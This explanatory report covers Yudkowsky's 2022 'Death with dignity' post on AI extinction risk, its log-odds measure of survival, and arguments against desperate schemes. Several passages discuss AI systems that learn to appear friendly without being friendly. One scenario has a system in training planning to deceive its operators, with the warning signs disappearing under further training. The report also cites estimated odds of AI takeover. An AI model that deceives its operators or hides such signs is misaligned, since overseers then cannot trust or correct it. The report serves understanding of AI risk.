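# “Death with dignity”: working to raise humanity's odds of surviving AI when failure looks near-certain

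## The 2022 “death with dignity” post and what it claimed

“Death with dignity” is a stance toward the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, first fully stated it in an online post on 1 April 2022. People who hold it think humanity will almost certainly not survive the arrival of AI more capable than itself, but they keep working to improve the odds. The phrase usually appears in debates about terminally ill patients who choose when to die, and that association has caused some misunderstanding, because Yudkowsky did not mean that anyone should stop trying.

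### Background

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. No such system exists yet, though several companies intend to build one. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. This is difficult partly because developers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure and let an optimization algorithm adjust them over trillions of words of text (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Nobody can tell from the finished numbers how the system will behave. Yudkowsky worries that this kind of training rewards a system for appearing friendly, and that the system can learn to appear friendly without acquiring friendly motives. The difference might show only once the system is capable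 enough to act in situations far from anything in its training.

Survival probability, or p, is the chance that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence. Many people in the field quote the complement, 1 − p, as "p(doom)". In this debate, a pessimist is someone who thinks p is close to zero on the present course. This view is unusual even among people who worry about AI. Many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

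Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By MIRI's account, he founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a serious problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next several years on mathematical questions that it thought alignment would depend on. By 2020 its leaders no longer expected their research, or anyone else's, to succeed in time.

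People who want to reduce the danger disagree about whether AI development should continue while they do it. Supporters of harm reduction assume that development will continue and try to make catastrophe less likely, while admitting that some risk would remain. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes plans for decreasing levels of institutional support. The estimated chance of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under the best-supported plan to 75% where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes a more recent proposal in which the United States and China agree to slow development and audit data centers, and superintelligence still arrives in 2040. Others want an enforced international halt to the development of more capable AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement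 that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation and track the world's AI chips, possibly for decades.

### The argument of the post

Yudkowsky published the post on LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of his essays on reasoning and AI. He begins by flatly predicting that humanity will not solve alignment, will not try very hard to, and will not put up much of a fight before it dies out.

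In support, Yudkowsky reviewed the field as he saw it in early 2022. He thought MIRI had not solved alignment but at least knew it. He considered the schemes of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, far too complicated to work before DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, destroyed the world. He gave the most space to Chris Olah's work on interpretability, the attempt to work out what a system is computing from its internal numbers. He imagined this research going fairly well.

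Suppose somebody at DeepMind can use Olah's methods to detect signs that a system in training might be planning to deceive its operators. Management asks what to do, but the person who found the signs has no remedy, because detecting that a system may be hostile doesn't require knowing how to build one that isn't. Management then justifies carrying on by saying that the evidence is uncertain, rival projects are close behind, and nothing would help anyway if the pessimists are right. Training continues, and the signs soon disappear. In a conversation MIRI had published a few months earlier, Yudkowsky imagined operators responding to such a disappearance by congratulating themselves that their latest fix had worked.

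In this story, everyone still dies despite a real warning from interpretability research. Yudkowsky expected that even if DeepMind and its competitor Anthropic both understood the danger and backed off, Facebook AI Research would build the fatal system perhaps a year later.

Yudkowsky then turned to how the forecast affects people's motivation. Doubling a chance of survival that rounds to 0% still leaves a chance that rounds to 0%, and it is hard to stay motivated by that. He suggested aiming instead to help humanity die “with slightly more dignity” than it otherwise would. By this standard, people earn credit for the difference their work makes, compared with a world in which they had not done it, even if the final result is the same.

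Yudkowsky ranked his examples roughly by how close each one comes to a world in which people survive, although humanity almost certainly dies in all of them. In the least dignified outcome, nobody notices the danger before it kills everyone. It is a little better if researchers try to adapt Olah's methods to the newest system but run out of time because the data format has changed. It is better again if they deliver the warning and managers overrule them for reasons that sound sensible. It is better still if the leading laboratories heed the warning and somebody else causes the disaster, or if they attempt an alignment scheme that the last sane observers give a chance of success nearer 0.1% than zero.

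He judged MIRI by the same standard. The institute had tried and failed to solve alignment, and he was sad about the failure but did not regret the attempt. Nobody could have known in advance that a serious effort would fall short, and it might have been enough. He thought the alternative was to work on easy problems irrelevant to the real one and enjoy an illusion of progress. MIRI's work had at least left a few people who understood why training an AI to seem friendly would not make it friendly, though he expected the world to ignore them.

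Yudkowsky also made a practical argument, which he called the post's “real subtext”. The pessimists might be wrong about something fundamental in a way that makes survival easier, and a civilization already making a serious effort would be better able to use such a surprise, or “miracle”. He immediately told readers not to count on one. Most of the rest of the post is a dialogue with an imagined questioner about how to behave in the meantime. Yudkowsky refused to accept the coming deaths or to stop regretting them, and he rejected public hysteria, comforting lies and desperate schemes. He said he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

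### How serious it was

Yudkowsky published the post on April Fool's Day, which invited readers to take it as a joke. Near the end, he explains that he wanted to speak plainly about the end of the world while leaving an easy way out for readers who might otherwise panic. His questioner then asks whether the post is an April Fool's prank. He replies that of course it is, then that it is a preview of what he might need to say later, and then that the questioner should decide what to believe by figuring out what is true.

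Yudkowsky had been using the phrase in earnest since the previous year. In September 2021 he took questions from a group of anonymous invitees in a chat room, and MIRI published the transcript that November. One participant asked how he would reassign researchers if he were dictator of the field. He answered that he did not know and saw no way out through hard work alone. The best he could offer was to prepare for an unknown miracle, and he said this preparation probably looked like “Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline”, meaning in the course of events a person thinks most likely. Asked what that would involve, he made fairly ordinary suggestions. More laboratories could keep their research secret, and the leading ones could coordinate instead of racing. National security officials could explain to their foreign counterparts that stealing and running the code of a human-level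 AI was as bad as a full nuclear launch. He was not sure that anyone could do these things in practice, and he added that none of them would save humanity without technical progress on alignment.

By the end of that November, Yudkowsky was already ranking failures by how dignified they were. In another conversation that MIRI published, he discussed how developers might train an AI system to accept correction from humans. A careful developer keeps some test situations out of the training, so that good behavior in them counts as evidence. Yudkowsky described training directly on those situations as one undignified way to die. He considered it less dignified to see bad behavior in the tests and proceed anyway, and even less dignified never to have thought of separate tests. The April 2022 post added a unit of measurement and a set of rules to this way of speaking.

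Jeffrey Ladish, who also worked on AI risk, disliked the slogan but had no doubt about the content. He wrote in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) that he had heard Yudkowsky say basically all of it on other days of the year. In December 2025, Kraus found that Yudkowsky's pessimism had remained stable since the post.

The most authoritative answer came from Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI. He wrote it as an online comment and showed it to Yudkowsky and to Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, who both endorsed it. Bensinger said the only jokes were the title, which announced “death with dignity” as a new MIRI strategy, and the closing answer about April Fool's Day. He found the title funny partly because neither a belief that doom is likely nor a mental device for staying motivated is a strategy. He said the rest of the post gave Yudkowsky's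 honest views, with no more hyperbole than usual. The person he was replying to said it was hardly surprising that a post that joked about which of its parts were jokes had caused confusion.

Bensinger also rejected several possible readings of the title. He said MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, did not require current or future researchers to think in terms of dignity, did not tell them what probabilities to hold, and had not made pessimism a fixed part of its identity. Soares's estimates, for example, had moved in both directions. In 2014, by a newspaper's paraphrase, he saw a 5% chance that anyone would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose into double digits for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where some of the key people in the field impressed him, and came back down when politics worsened and those people impressed him less. Bensinger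 did confirm that the largest share of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought success very unlikely and would run the organization accordingly.

The figure of 0% was not literal, but Yudkowsky's actual estimate is harder to establish. Bensinger did not know it. He said that a survival probability of one in a billion would have shocked him, whereas one in 100,000, though much lower than his own estimate, would not have made him suspect a misunderstanding. Kraus cites Yudkowsky telling the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If the same probability applies to humanity as a whole, humanity's chance of survival is about one in 200.

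### What MIRI's researchers thought

Not everyone at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, was as pessimistic as he was. Bensinger denied that everyone on its research team put the chance of success below 5%, citing a survey he had run in May 2021. He had sent it to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, 17 of them at MIRI. Forty-four replied, including five who gave MIRI as their affiliation. Those five answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98% to one of the survey's two questions.

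Bensinger referred to these numbers as p(doom), but the question asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be “drastically less than it could have been” because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. That includes extinction through misaligned AI, but also a future in which humanity survives and misses most of what it could have achieved. One respondent found this confusing and tried to give an answer between the two readings. Another, who answered 50%, noted that the question might also cover worlds in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, and would have said something like 15% on a narrower reading. The question also leaves out disasters in which an AI system does what its owners intend, so subtracting the answers from 100% does not give a survival probability.

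With that caution, the answers are still evidence against the idea that MIRI as a whole considered failure certain. Two of the five fit Yudkowsky's forecast. The other three imply roughly a one-in-three chance of avoiding the kind of loss in question, which is worrying but far from 0%. Five volunteers cannot show how opinion was divided across a research team, and Bensinger acknowledged that the sample might be biased in either direction. The replies also came eleven months before the post, although he did not think the range of views had changed much by then. The MIRI answers were high for the field, as the median answer to the same question among all respondents was 30%, less than half the lowest MIRI figure.

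### Forecast, measure and conduct

People at the same institute disagreed this much about the odds, so the parts of the post are worth considering separately. A reader may accept one and reject another. Ladish divided the post in much this way within weeks of its publication.

Yudkowsky's forecast that humanity will almost certainly fail depends on how hard alignment is and how developers compete, both of which remain in dispute. Kraus, reviewing the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case, argued that they had not settled how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. For instance, AI systems too weak to be dangerous might help align stronger ones. Kraus thought it equally premature for skeptics to claim they had won the argument.

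Yudkowsky measured dignity in log-odds of survival, the logarithm of p divided by (1 − p), where p is humanity's chance of surviving. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival therefore contributes one bit. The measure does not depend on the forecast of near-certain failure, so someone who thinks humanity has an even chance can use it too.

The post also urged people to keep living mentally in the world they believe to be real, tell the truth about it, and keep their ethics. Yudkowsky argued that this behavior improves the odds, because people who have lied to each other cannot easily cooperate when an opportunity comes. He also asked why anyone should violate their principles for a rescue that will not succeed. That second argument depends on his forecast of near-certain failure, so it is weaker for a reader who thinks the rescue might work. Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's forecast and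 measure of dignity for the sake of argument and agreed with the strategy, but still thought “dying with dignity” was the wrong frame of mind in which to pursue it.

Pessimists raise the normalization objection against harm-reduction plans. They argue that presenting a plan with a high residual risk teaches people to treat that risk as acceptable. The same objection may apply to Yudkowsky's own stance, since he asked people to keep working calmly while expecting almost certain extinction.

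## Measuring progress in log-odds of survival

Yudkowsky measured dignity in bits, a unit from ordinary probability theory. Bits work well for tracking small improvements, but relying on them can lead to bad choices about gambles.

### Odds, bits and the logistic curve

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If humanity's survival probability, p, is 1%, the odds of survival are 1 to 99. The formula for log-odds in base 2 is

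L = log₂(p / (1 − p))

and the unit is the bit. An even chance of survival has log-odds of 0, a 1% chance has about −6.6, and a 99% chance has about +6.6. Each added bit doubles the odds.

The formula p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−L)) turns log-odds back into probability. Its graph is the S-shaped logistic success curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The slope at any point is

dp/dL = p(1 − p) · ln 2

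where ln 2 is about 0.693. The slope is greatest at p = 50%, at about 17 percentage points per bit, and falls toward zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. It applies to small changes, and a whole bit is large enough for the curve to bend along the way, so the table gives exact results for a whole bit.

| Survival probability | Log-odds | Probability after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
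| 0.1% | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.63 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | +3.17 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | +6.63 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Yudkowsky's shorthand, that one bit doubles the chance of survival, is nearly exact at low probabilities, where going from 1% to 2% takes 1.01 bits. It fails at higher probabilities, where going from 40% to 80% takes 2.6 bits.

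His joke that doubling humanity's chances would take them “from 0% to 0%” depends on rounding small chances down to zero. A chance of exactly 0% would have log-odds of minus infinity, and no number of doublings would raise it.

Yudkowsky had made nearly the same joke in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods, and its head doesn't take security seriously. She begs Coral, a security expert, to help, because raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral replies that improvements multiply the odds. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, some very tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which, rounded, takes the chance of success from 0.0% to 0.0%. That fivefold improvement is worth 2.3 bits, while reaching Amber's 10% from the same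 starting odds would take almost 17.

Coral thinks this is a reason to give up on the company. She would rather work on a project with a 15% chance of success, where effort might raise the chance to 30% or even 80%. Going from 15% to 30% takes only 1.3 bits, fewer than she might contribute to the hopeless company, but it adds 15 percentage points instead of 0.0004. Bits are therefore a poor way to choose between projects that succeed or fail separately. In 2022 Yudkowsky was counting contributions to a single event, the survival of humanity, so he did not face that choice. But anyone deciding between AI risk and another cause is in Coral's position and needs to compare actual probabilities.

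### Adding bits together

Bits are convenient because they add when each project multiplies the odds. Suppose the probability of survival starts at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and ten projects each contribute one bit by doubling the odds. Together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds become 1,024 to 999, and the probability of survival rises to about 50.6%.

Most of that rise comes late. After five projects, the chance of survival is only 3.1%, and after nine it is 33.9%. The tenth adds 16.7 percentage points and the first adds only 0.1, but the order is arbitrary. Any of the ten would add 16.7 points if the other nine had already succeeded, and would look almost useless alone. Counting in bits gives them equal credit, which seems fair, and it lets people see progress long before the percentage rises much.

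Yudkowsky accepted that enough bits would mean survival, but he didn't expect enough. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits between them, and further bad news to make the situation worse. Bad news is measured in bits too, so if projects add three bits and bad news removes four, the odds are halved.

Adding up projects' gains in log-odds requires each project to multiply the odds of survival by the same factor whatever else happens. That could be roughly true if alignment has a fixed but unknown difficulty, many efforts add up toward overcoming it, and the uncertainty about the difficulty follows a logistic distribution. Nobody has shown that AI risk works this way, and even Coral says only that there is "often" a logistic curve.

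If two teams discover the same flaw in a training method, the second discovery may add nothing. Starting from a 1% chance of survival, two independent one-bit projects raise it to 3.9%, while two that duplicate each other raise it only to 1.98%.

Projects can also depend on each other. As in Yudkowsky's DeepMind story, a warning may be useless without a remedy, and a remedy may be useless if nobody knows it is needed. Each project then contributes zero bits when counted separately, although the two together might contribute several.

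Some kinds of work can raise the log-odds of survival only by a limited amount. Suppose humanity survives only if researchers find a technical solution, which has a 2% chance, and laboratories then use it, which has a 5% chance. The chance of survival is therefore 0.1%. Doubling the chance that laboratories cooperate adds about one bit, but that chance can double only four times before it approaches 100%. Even perfect cooperation would raise the chance of survival only to 2%, a gain of a little over four bits, however many projects on cooperation succeed.

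A project might instead open a separate route to survival, with a 1% chance of working even if everything else fails. It would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 1.1%, a gain of 3.5 bits. If the chance were already 50%, the same project would raise it to 50.5%, a gain of 0.03 bits. The project's gain in bits therefore depends on what other people have already achieved.

Uncertainty about the forecast also complicates the calculation. Suppose a pessimist gives a 99% chance to a model where the probability of survival is 0.1%, and a 1% chance to a more hopeful model where it is one in three. The overall probability of survival is then about 0.43%. A project that adds one bit under either model raises it to about 0.70%, a gain of only 0.69 bits. About 63% of the increase in probability comes from the hopeful model, because one bit raises survival from about 33% to 50% in that model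 but only from 0.1% to about 0.2% in the other.

This expresses the post's “real subtext” in numbers, but the log-odds score obscures it. As one reader commented under the post, a one-bit gain counts the same whatever the starting odds, so the score doesn't give extra weight to work that would make a difference if survival is more likely than it looks.

### Gambles

When the result of each action is certain, the action with the highest probability p also has the highest log-odds L, because L rises whenever p rises. The two measures can rank actions differently when an action is a gamble.

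In this example, which is this report's own and not Yudkowsky's, humanity has a 1% chance of survival and can choose between two plans. The first would certainly raise the chance to 2%. The second is equally likely to raise it to 10% or cut it to 0.1%.

| Plan | Expected survival probability | Expected log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for sure | 2% | −5.61 |
| Even chance of 10% or 0.1% | 5.05% | −6.57 |

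The gamble is more than twice as good as the sure thing by expected probability, but worse by expected log-odds. Falling from 1% to 0.1% loses 3.3 bits, almost as much as the 3.5 bits gained by rising from 1% to 10%, although the fall is less than one percentage point and the rise is nine. Someone who maximized expected log-odds would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 1.04% chance of survival, which is barely better than doing nothing.

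A person who cares about survival should take the gamble. Humanity either survives or doesn't, so if surviving is equally valuable under both plans, the better plan is the one with the higher overall chance of survival. Choosing the sure 2% gives up about three percentage points, or around 240 million expected lives with 8 billion people alive.

Maximizing expected log-odds favors caution in this way only when p is low. Above 50%, it favors taking too much risk. Suppose the choice is between a plan with a sure 98% chance of survival and a gamble that is equally likely to yield a 90% or a 99.9% chance. The sure plan has the higher expected probability of survival (98% against 94.95%), but the gamble has the higher expected log-odds (+6.57 against +5.61). An optimist who followed the score would therefore choose the gamble and raise the chance of extinction by about three percentage points.

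A commenter under Yudkowsky's post raised the same problem with smaller numbers, comparing a sure 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble equally likely to yield a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The gamble gives an overall survival chance of 0.55%, which is better than 0.5%. Converting 0.55% into log-odds keeps the gamble ahead, but converting 0.1% and 1% separately and then averaging the results puts the sure 0.5% ahead. The phrase “humanity's log odds of survival” could refer to either calculation.

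The commenter also pointed out that averaging log-odds can make information look harmful. Suppose the chance of survival is 5.05% because it is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, depending on humanity's situation, and a test could reveal which. The log-odds are −4.23 before the test, and their average afterward is −6.57. Anyone who valued log-odds for their own sake would want to avoid the test, even though learning the answer does not make extinction more likely and might show people what to do. Avoiding it would also conflict with the stance's emphasis on facing the truth.

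Economists and gamblers routinely use logarithms for money without the trouble they cause here. *Weird Things About Money* explains why that practice is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. An amount of money is an outcome, and a person may value outcomes on any scale, including one where each doubling of wealth matters equally. A 2% chance of survival is uncertainty between two outcomes, and the axioms require a person to weigh those in direct proportion to their probabilities.

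### Yudkowsky's defense

Yudkowsky answered the commenter by comparing survival odds to a gambler's bankroll. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet should not accept a 51% chance of doubling their money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy. They should risk a fraction of it each time and let the gains multiply. Similarly, he argued, people who expect later opportunities to multiply humanity's odds should protect the odds they already have. He agreed that the long-term goal is to raise the absolute probability of survival, but favored log-odds as the short-term measure, at least until humanity left the flat part of the curve, where improving the log-odds adds little to that probability.

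The earlier example can test this defense. Suppose that after either plan, other people contribute some further number of bits.

| Later bits | Final survival after the sure 2% | Final survival after the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 5.05% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 23.9% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| 8 | 83.9% | 58.5% |

The cautious choice is better if enough further help is coming, because avoiding the loss then matters more than securing the win. Eight more bits would raise the sure 2% chance of survival to 83.9%. After a win, they would raise the 10% chance to 96.6%, which is only a little higher, but after a loss they would leave the chance of survival at 20.4%.

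The commenter had a good reply. People who expect humanity's odds to keep improving should already include that improvement in their estimate. Someone who would put survival at 1% without further improvement, but is certain that six more bits are coming, should put it at 39% now. The bankroll argument therefore suits people who are fairly hopeful about the future, not pessimists.

Suppose humanity will gain either eight more bits or none. The sure 2% then beats the gamble only if the chance of gaining those eight bits is at least about 11%. A person who believed that would also put overall survival at about 11% once the sure plan was in place. Someone who thinks humanity has a 1% chance of survival and that substantial help is very unlikely should still gamble. The exact threshold depends on the gamble, but a person cannot expect almost certain failure and also justify caution by a long run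 of future successes.

This example is not a reason to try reckless schemes in practice, because it assumes that everyone knows the true probabilities. Yudkowsky argues at length in his post that people who propose desperate plans usually overestimate their chances of success. If a supposed 10% chance is really 0.1%, the gamble makes things worse.

### How much a bit is worth

The number of expected lives that one bit adds depends heavily on the starting probability of survival. At 0.0001%, or one in a million, one more bit adds about another chance in a million, which is 8,000 expected lives among 8 billion people. A project that saved 8,000 people would be a great achievement by ordinary standards. At 50%, one bit adds about 1.3 billion expected lives, more than 160,000 times as many.

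The good a bit does therefore depends on the starting chance of survival, which is hard to know. A bit saves about 40 million expected lives if that chance is one in 200, as Yudkowsky's remark to Roose implies, and 80,000 if it is one in 100,000, which Bensinger did not rule out. People who agree that a project contributes one bit can still disagree by a factor of about 500 about how much good it does, and such differences also affect which larger plans they support.

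Counting future generations would raise all these numbers but leave the ratios the same. A bit gained when p is near 50% would still be worth far more than one gained when p is near zero. To decide how much money or time to spend, or how much personal risk to take, a person needs to know the change in p as well as the number of bits.

### What kind of unit it is

Some of Yudkowsky's language makes dignity sound valuable in itself. He wrote about what would look better on humanity's tombstone and promised a hundred personal dignity points to anyone who earned one for the species. If he meant that literally, his followers would have a reason to refuse good gambles and avoid useful tests.

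But he says he worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, because the probability curve is steeper there, which he thought made those times more important. On a log-odds scale, all times are equally important, so he was deciding how hard to work by the change in probability, as someone who wants humanity to survive should.

Bensinger described maximizing dignity as a reframing of maximizing the probability that humanity survives and flourishes, meant to guard against wishful thinking. On that reading, the bit is just a unit of measurement. People can measure projects in bits without believing that every bit matters equally, as they can with wealth and dollars. The unit is then harmless as long as they convert bits back to probabilities before making a risky choice.

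Yudkowsky also wanted the unit to help people keep working. Cleo Nardo's *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains how it might. People who care about survival but see no decent chance of securing it often do nothing. Ideally they would change their psychology and keep working anyway, but Nardo thinks that is very hard. They could instead persuade themselves that survival is likely, or change their goal from humanity's survival to increasing its log-odds of survival. Survival is all-or-nothing, and a pessimist expects failure, but people can increase the log-odds by some amount even if everybody ends up dying.

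Nardo acknowledges that changing either beliefs or goals is risky, because the best action under the new belief or goal may not be the best under the old one. The argument for changing the goal is that someone who decides to believe a scheme will work has to adjust their other beliefs to fit, and soon makes poor predictions about AI in general. Changing a goal doesn't require changing any beliefs about the world. Whether the new goal keeps people working is a separate, psychological question.

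Nardo's comparison of this milder kind of corruption to “Trying to Try” is a warning as well as a reassurance. In that older essay, Yudkowsky criticized people who aim to make a good attempt instead of aiming to succeed. Such a person can buy a lottery ticket with their last dollar and truthfully say they did their best with what they had. The same could happen with dignity. A researcher who wants to contribute something may stop at the first project that seems to qualify, while one who wants humanity to survive has a reason to keep looking for a better one.

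Nobody can measure humanity's log-odds of survival either, or rerun history without a project to see how many bits it contributed. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the American officials known as the Whiz Kids managed the Vietnam War by the figures available to them, such as casualty statistics and kill ratios, which improved even though the United States lost the war. The essay suggests that benchmarks and evaluations of AI systems could mislead people in the same way. Someone counting dignity has to use a visible substitute, perhaps papers published or warnings delivered, and could accumulate many of these without changing p at all.

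## Why pessimists refuse to bet on convenient assumptions

A person who expects almost certain failure can easily talk themselves into betting everything on one unlikely plan. Yudkowsky spent much of his 2022 post arguing against this, and he defended his rules about honesty and ethics partly on the same grounds.

### The tempting argument

In the post's dialogue, the imagined questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and has heard good arguments that it can't work. The questioner wants to go ahead anyway, reasoning in four steps:

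1. If the scheme can't work, everyone dies whatever anybody does.
2. In that case, nothing the questioner does makes any difference.
3. All the value of the questioner's choices therefore lies in possible worlds where the scheme works.
4. The questioner should act as if it will work.

Given the first step, the next two follow. An action's expected value is the sum of its value if the scheme can work and its value if the scheme can't, each weighted by its probability. If everyone dies in the second case whatever we do, that term is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison. People sensibly reason this way in some emergencies. Someone trapped in a burning room with one door should try the handle, even if the door is probably locked.

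The first step is the weak one, because humanity might also survive for a reason unrelated to the scheme. Suppose a group of researchers keeps its people, money and reputation in good order, and this gives humanity a 0.4% chance of surviving through some unforeseen development. Putting everything into the scheme adds a 0.1% chance that the scheme works but cuts the other chance to 0.2%. The total falls from 0.4% to about 0.3%, so the group would have made extinction more likely even if it was right that the scheme might work.

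The fourth step could mean that the questioner chooses whatever action would be best if the scheme works, without believing that it will, or it could mean that the questioner comes to believe it. The belief would affect other decisions too. One commenter under the post imagined a person who decides early in life to build a time machine, because success would be immensely valuable, and who later can't bear to admit that it looks impossible. All of that person's plans then have to assume that time travel works.

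### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky's most basic objection was that humanity probably wouldn't survive because a convenient assumption turned out to be true. He thought that if it survived, it would be because some people kept working on the problem as it really appeared until something unexpectedly helpful happened, and had the resources and clear heads to use it. Some helpful surprise is much more likely than the particular one a scheme needs. If the pessimists could be wrong in 50 helpful ways, each with a 0.01% chance, the chance of at least one is about 0.5%, while a scheme that needs one in particular has only a 0.01% chance. Yudkowsky gave no historical evidence for his view of how humanity would survive, and it is hard to imagine what evidence there could be. But the argument depends only on the modest claim that helpful surprises are varied and hard to predict.

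He added that people rarely stop at one assumption. They run into another unpleasant fact, decide that they are doomed if it is true, and assume it away too. Suppose a scheme requires that current training methods can produce a controllable system, that the leading laboratory adopts the scheme, that its competitors hold off for two years, and that nobody steals the code. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true falls quickly as assumptions are added.

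| Assumptions made | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% |

A person who has made four independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, may still feel that they are working on a 20% chance, when the chance that all four are true is one in 625. Yudkowsky said that if expected value ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it exactly once, and that people who think this way usually don't count how many times they have done it.

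The multiplication is correct only if the assumptions are independent. If the first came true and made each of the others 60% likely, the combined chance would be 4.3%, about 27 times higher. Almost any outcome, including the extinction that pessimists predict, also looks improbable when divided into enough steps. The example is therefore a reason to keep a running total, estimating the probability of each assumption given the ones before it, but not a reason to dismiss every plan with several parts.

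Yudkowsky also distrusted people's initial estimates. If a plan for a complicated, untested field seemed in theory to have a 40% chance of working, he would put its real chance at 0%. Even a plan that seemed to him certain to work might have only a 50% chance. If "certain" means 99%, dividing the odds by 99 gives roughly both figures. Odds of 99 to 1 become even, and a 40% chance, which is odds of 2 to 3, falls to about 0.7%.

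He expected such a large discount because AI is new, developers can't fully test a dangerous system before they face it, and some of the forces involved work against them. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral first asks how novel a project is, and she takes it more seriously when she hears that its builders would have to invent their own best practices. An earlier dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, compares how two programmers think about protecting a file of passwords. An ordinary cautious programmer puts it in a specially protected part of the disk. A programmer with what Yudkowsky calls security mindset is bothered by having to assume that nobody can read the file, since the protective code may have bugs or an attacker may find a way around it. The questioner in the 2022 post keeps adding assumptions, while good security engineers try to reduce the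 number they need.

A September 2021 chat that MIRI published contains a real example of a plan with a missing piece. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, listed 14 reasons to think that mathematical proof could keep AI systems safe. Several were solid, such as that computers can check proofs with little computation and that an early AI system could already prove 56% of the theorems in a large collection. Yudkowsky asked what the safety theorem would be. A proof that the computer multiplies a system's internal numbers accurately doesn't show whether the system is trying to harm people. Omohundro answered that engineers could start with limited systems and precise physical constraints, such as a robot butler that can't leave the house. He was not making the desperate argument, but his proposal still depended on a step nobody knew how to carry out for the most dangerous systems.

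Yudkowsky based his discount on intuition rather than a record of past projects. He also meant it for plans that are supposed to save the world by themselves. A project that only has to improve the odds a little can still be worthwhile after a heavy discount.

Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that desperate schemes usually do damage. They take people and money away from realistic work, and their inventors tend to dismiss criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. Criticism is the most likely way to find out that a plan is harmful. One commenter asked about risky strategies that people had previously rejected, arguing that a cornered rat should always fight. Yudkowsky asked whether those strategies had serious downsides if they failed. He was much happier with last-ditch plans that wouldn't ruin whatever hope remained.

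Yudkowsky did not object to long odds in themselves. Another reader proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, who might grow up to solve alignment. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded dignified. He doubted there was enough time for it to help, but he favored starting anyway.

### Preparing for an unknown surprise

Yudkowsky's positive advice was to prepare for a miracle without guessing which one it would be. The word "miracle" misled people, including Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in late 2021. Ngo told him that the word suggested a chance so small that he hadn't taken the advice as practical. He asked whether the chance of a miracle saving humanity was above or below 10%. Yudkowsky said below, but largely because humanity seemed so unprepared to take advantage of one.

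Preparation is valuable even to someone who can't make a miracle more likely. If a helpful surprise has a 10% chance of happening and humanity would manage to use it 5% of the time, the chance of survival by this route is 0.5%. Preparation that raised the 5% to 10% would double that chance to 1%.

In its summary of the 2021 conversations, MIRI explained that no specific miracle seemed likely enough to focus on, so Yudkowsky recommended work that would help in many situations. He wanted to find more exceptional researchers and to build the capacity for large, secret experiments in machine learning. He said in the September chat that he had a few ideas, which he called stupid, but no sizable team of trustworthy people to try them with. He thought any world that got a miracle would plausibly need such a team, so he wanted to create one immediately. He would have settled for five people at Anthropic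 working separately from the rest of the company. One participant thought this was quite achievable, since the necessary people and computing power were not that hard to find.

The team had to exist in advance because a breakthrough in alignment would still take time to turn into a working system. Yudkowsky thought that if laboratories kept publishing until the last few months, competitors might need only three more months to build a dangerous system of their own. He described the remaining time as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing for status and higher pay. He wished DeepMind would let researchers keep discoveries secret without losing promotions. He also wanted it to limit who knew about sensitive work, because he expected a secret shared by 150 employees to leak.

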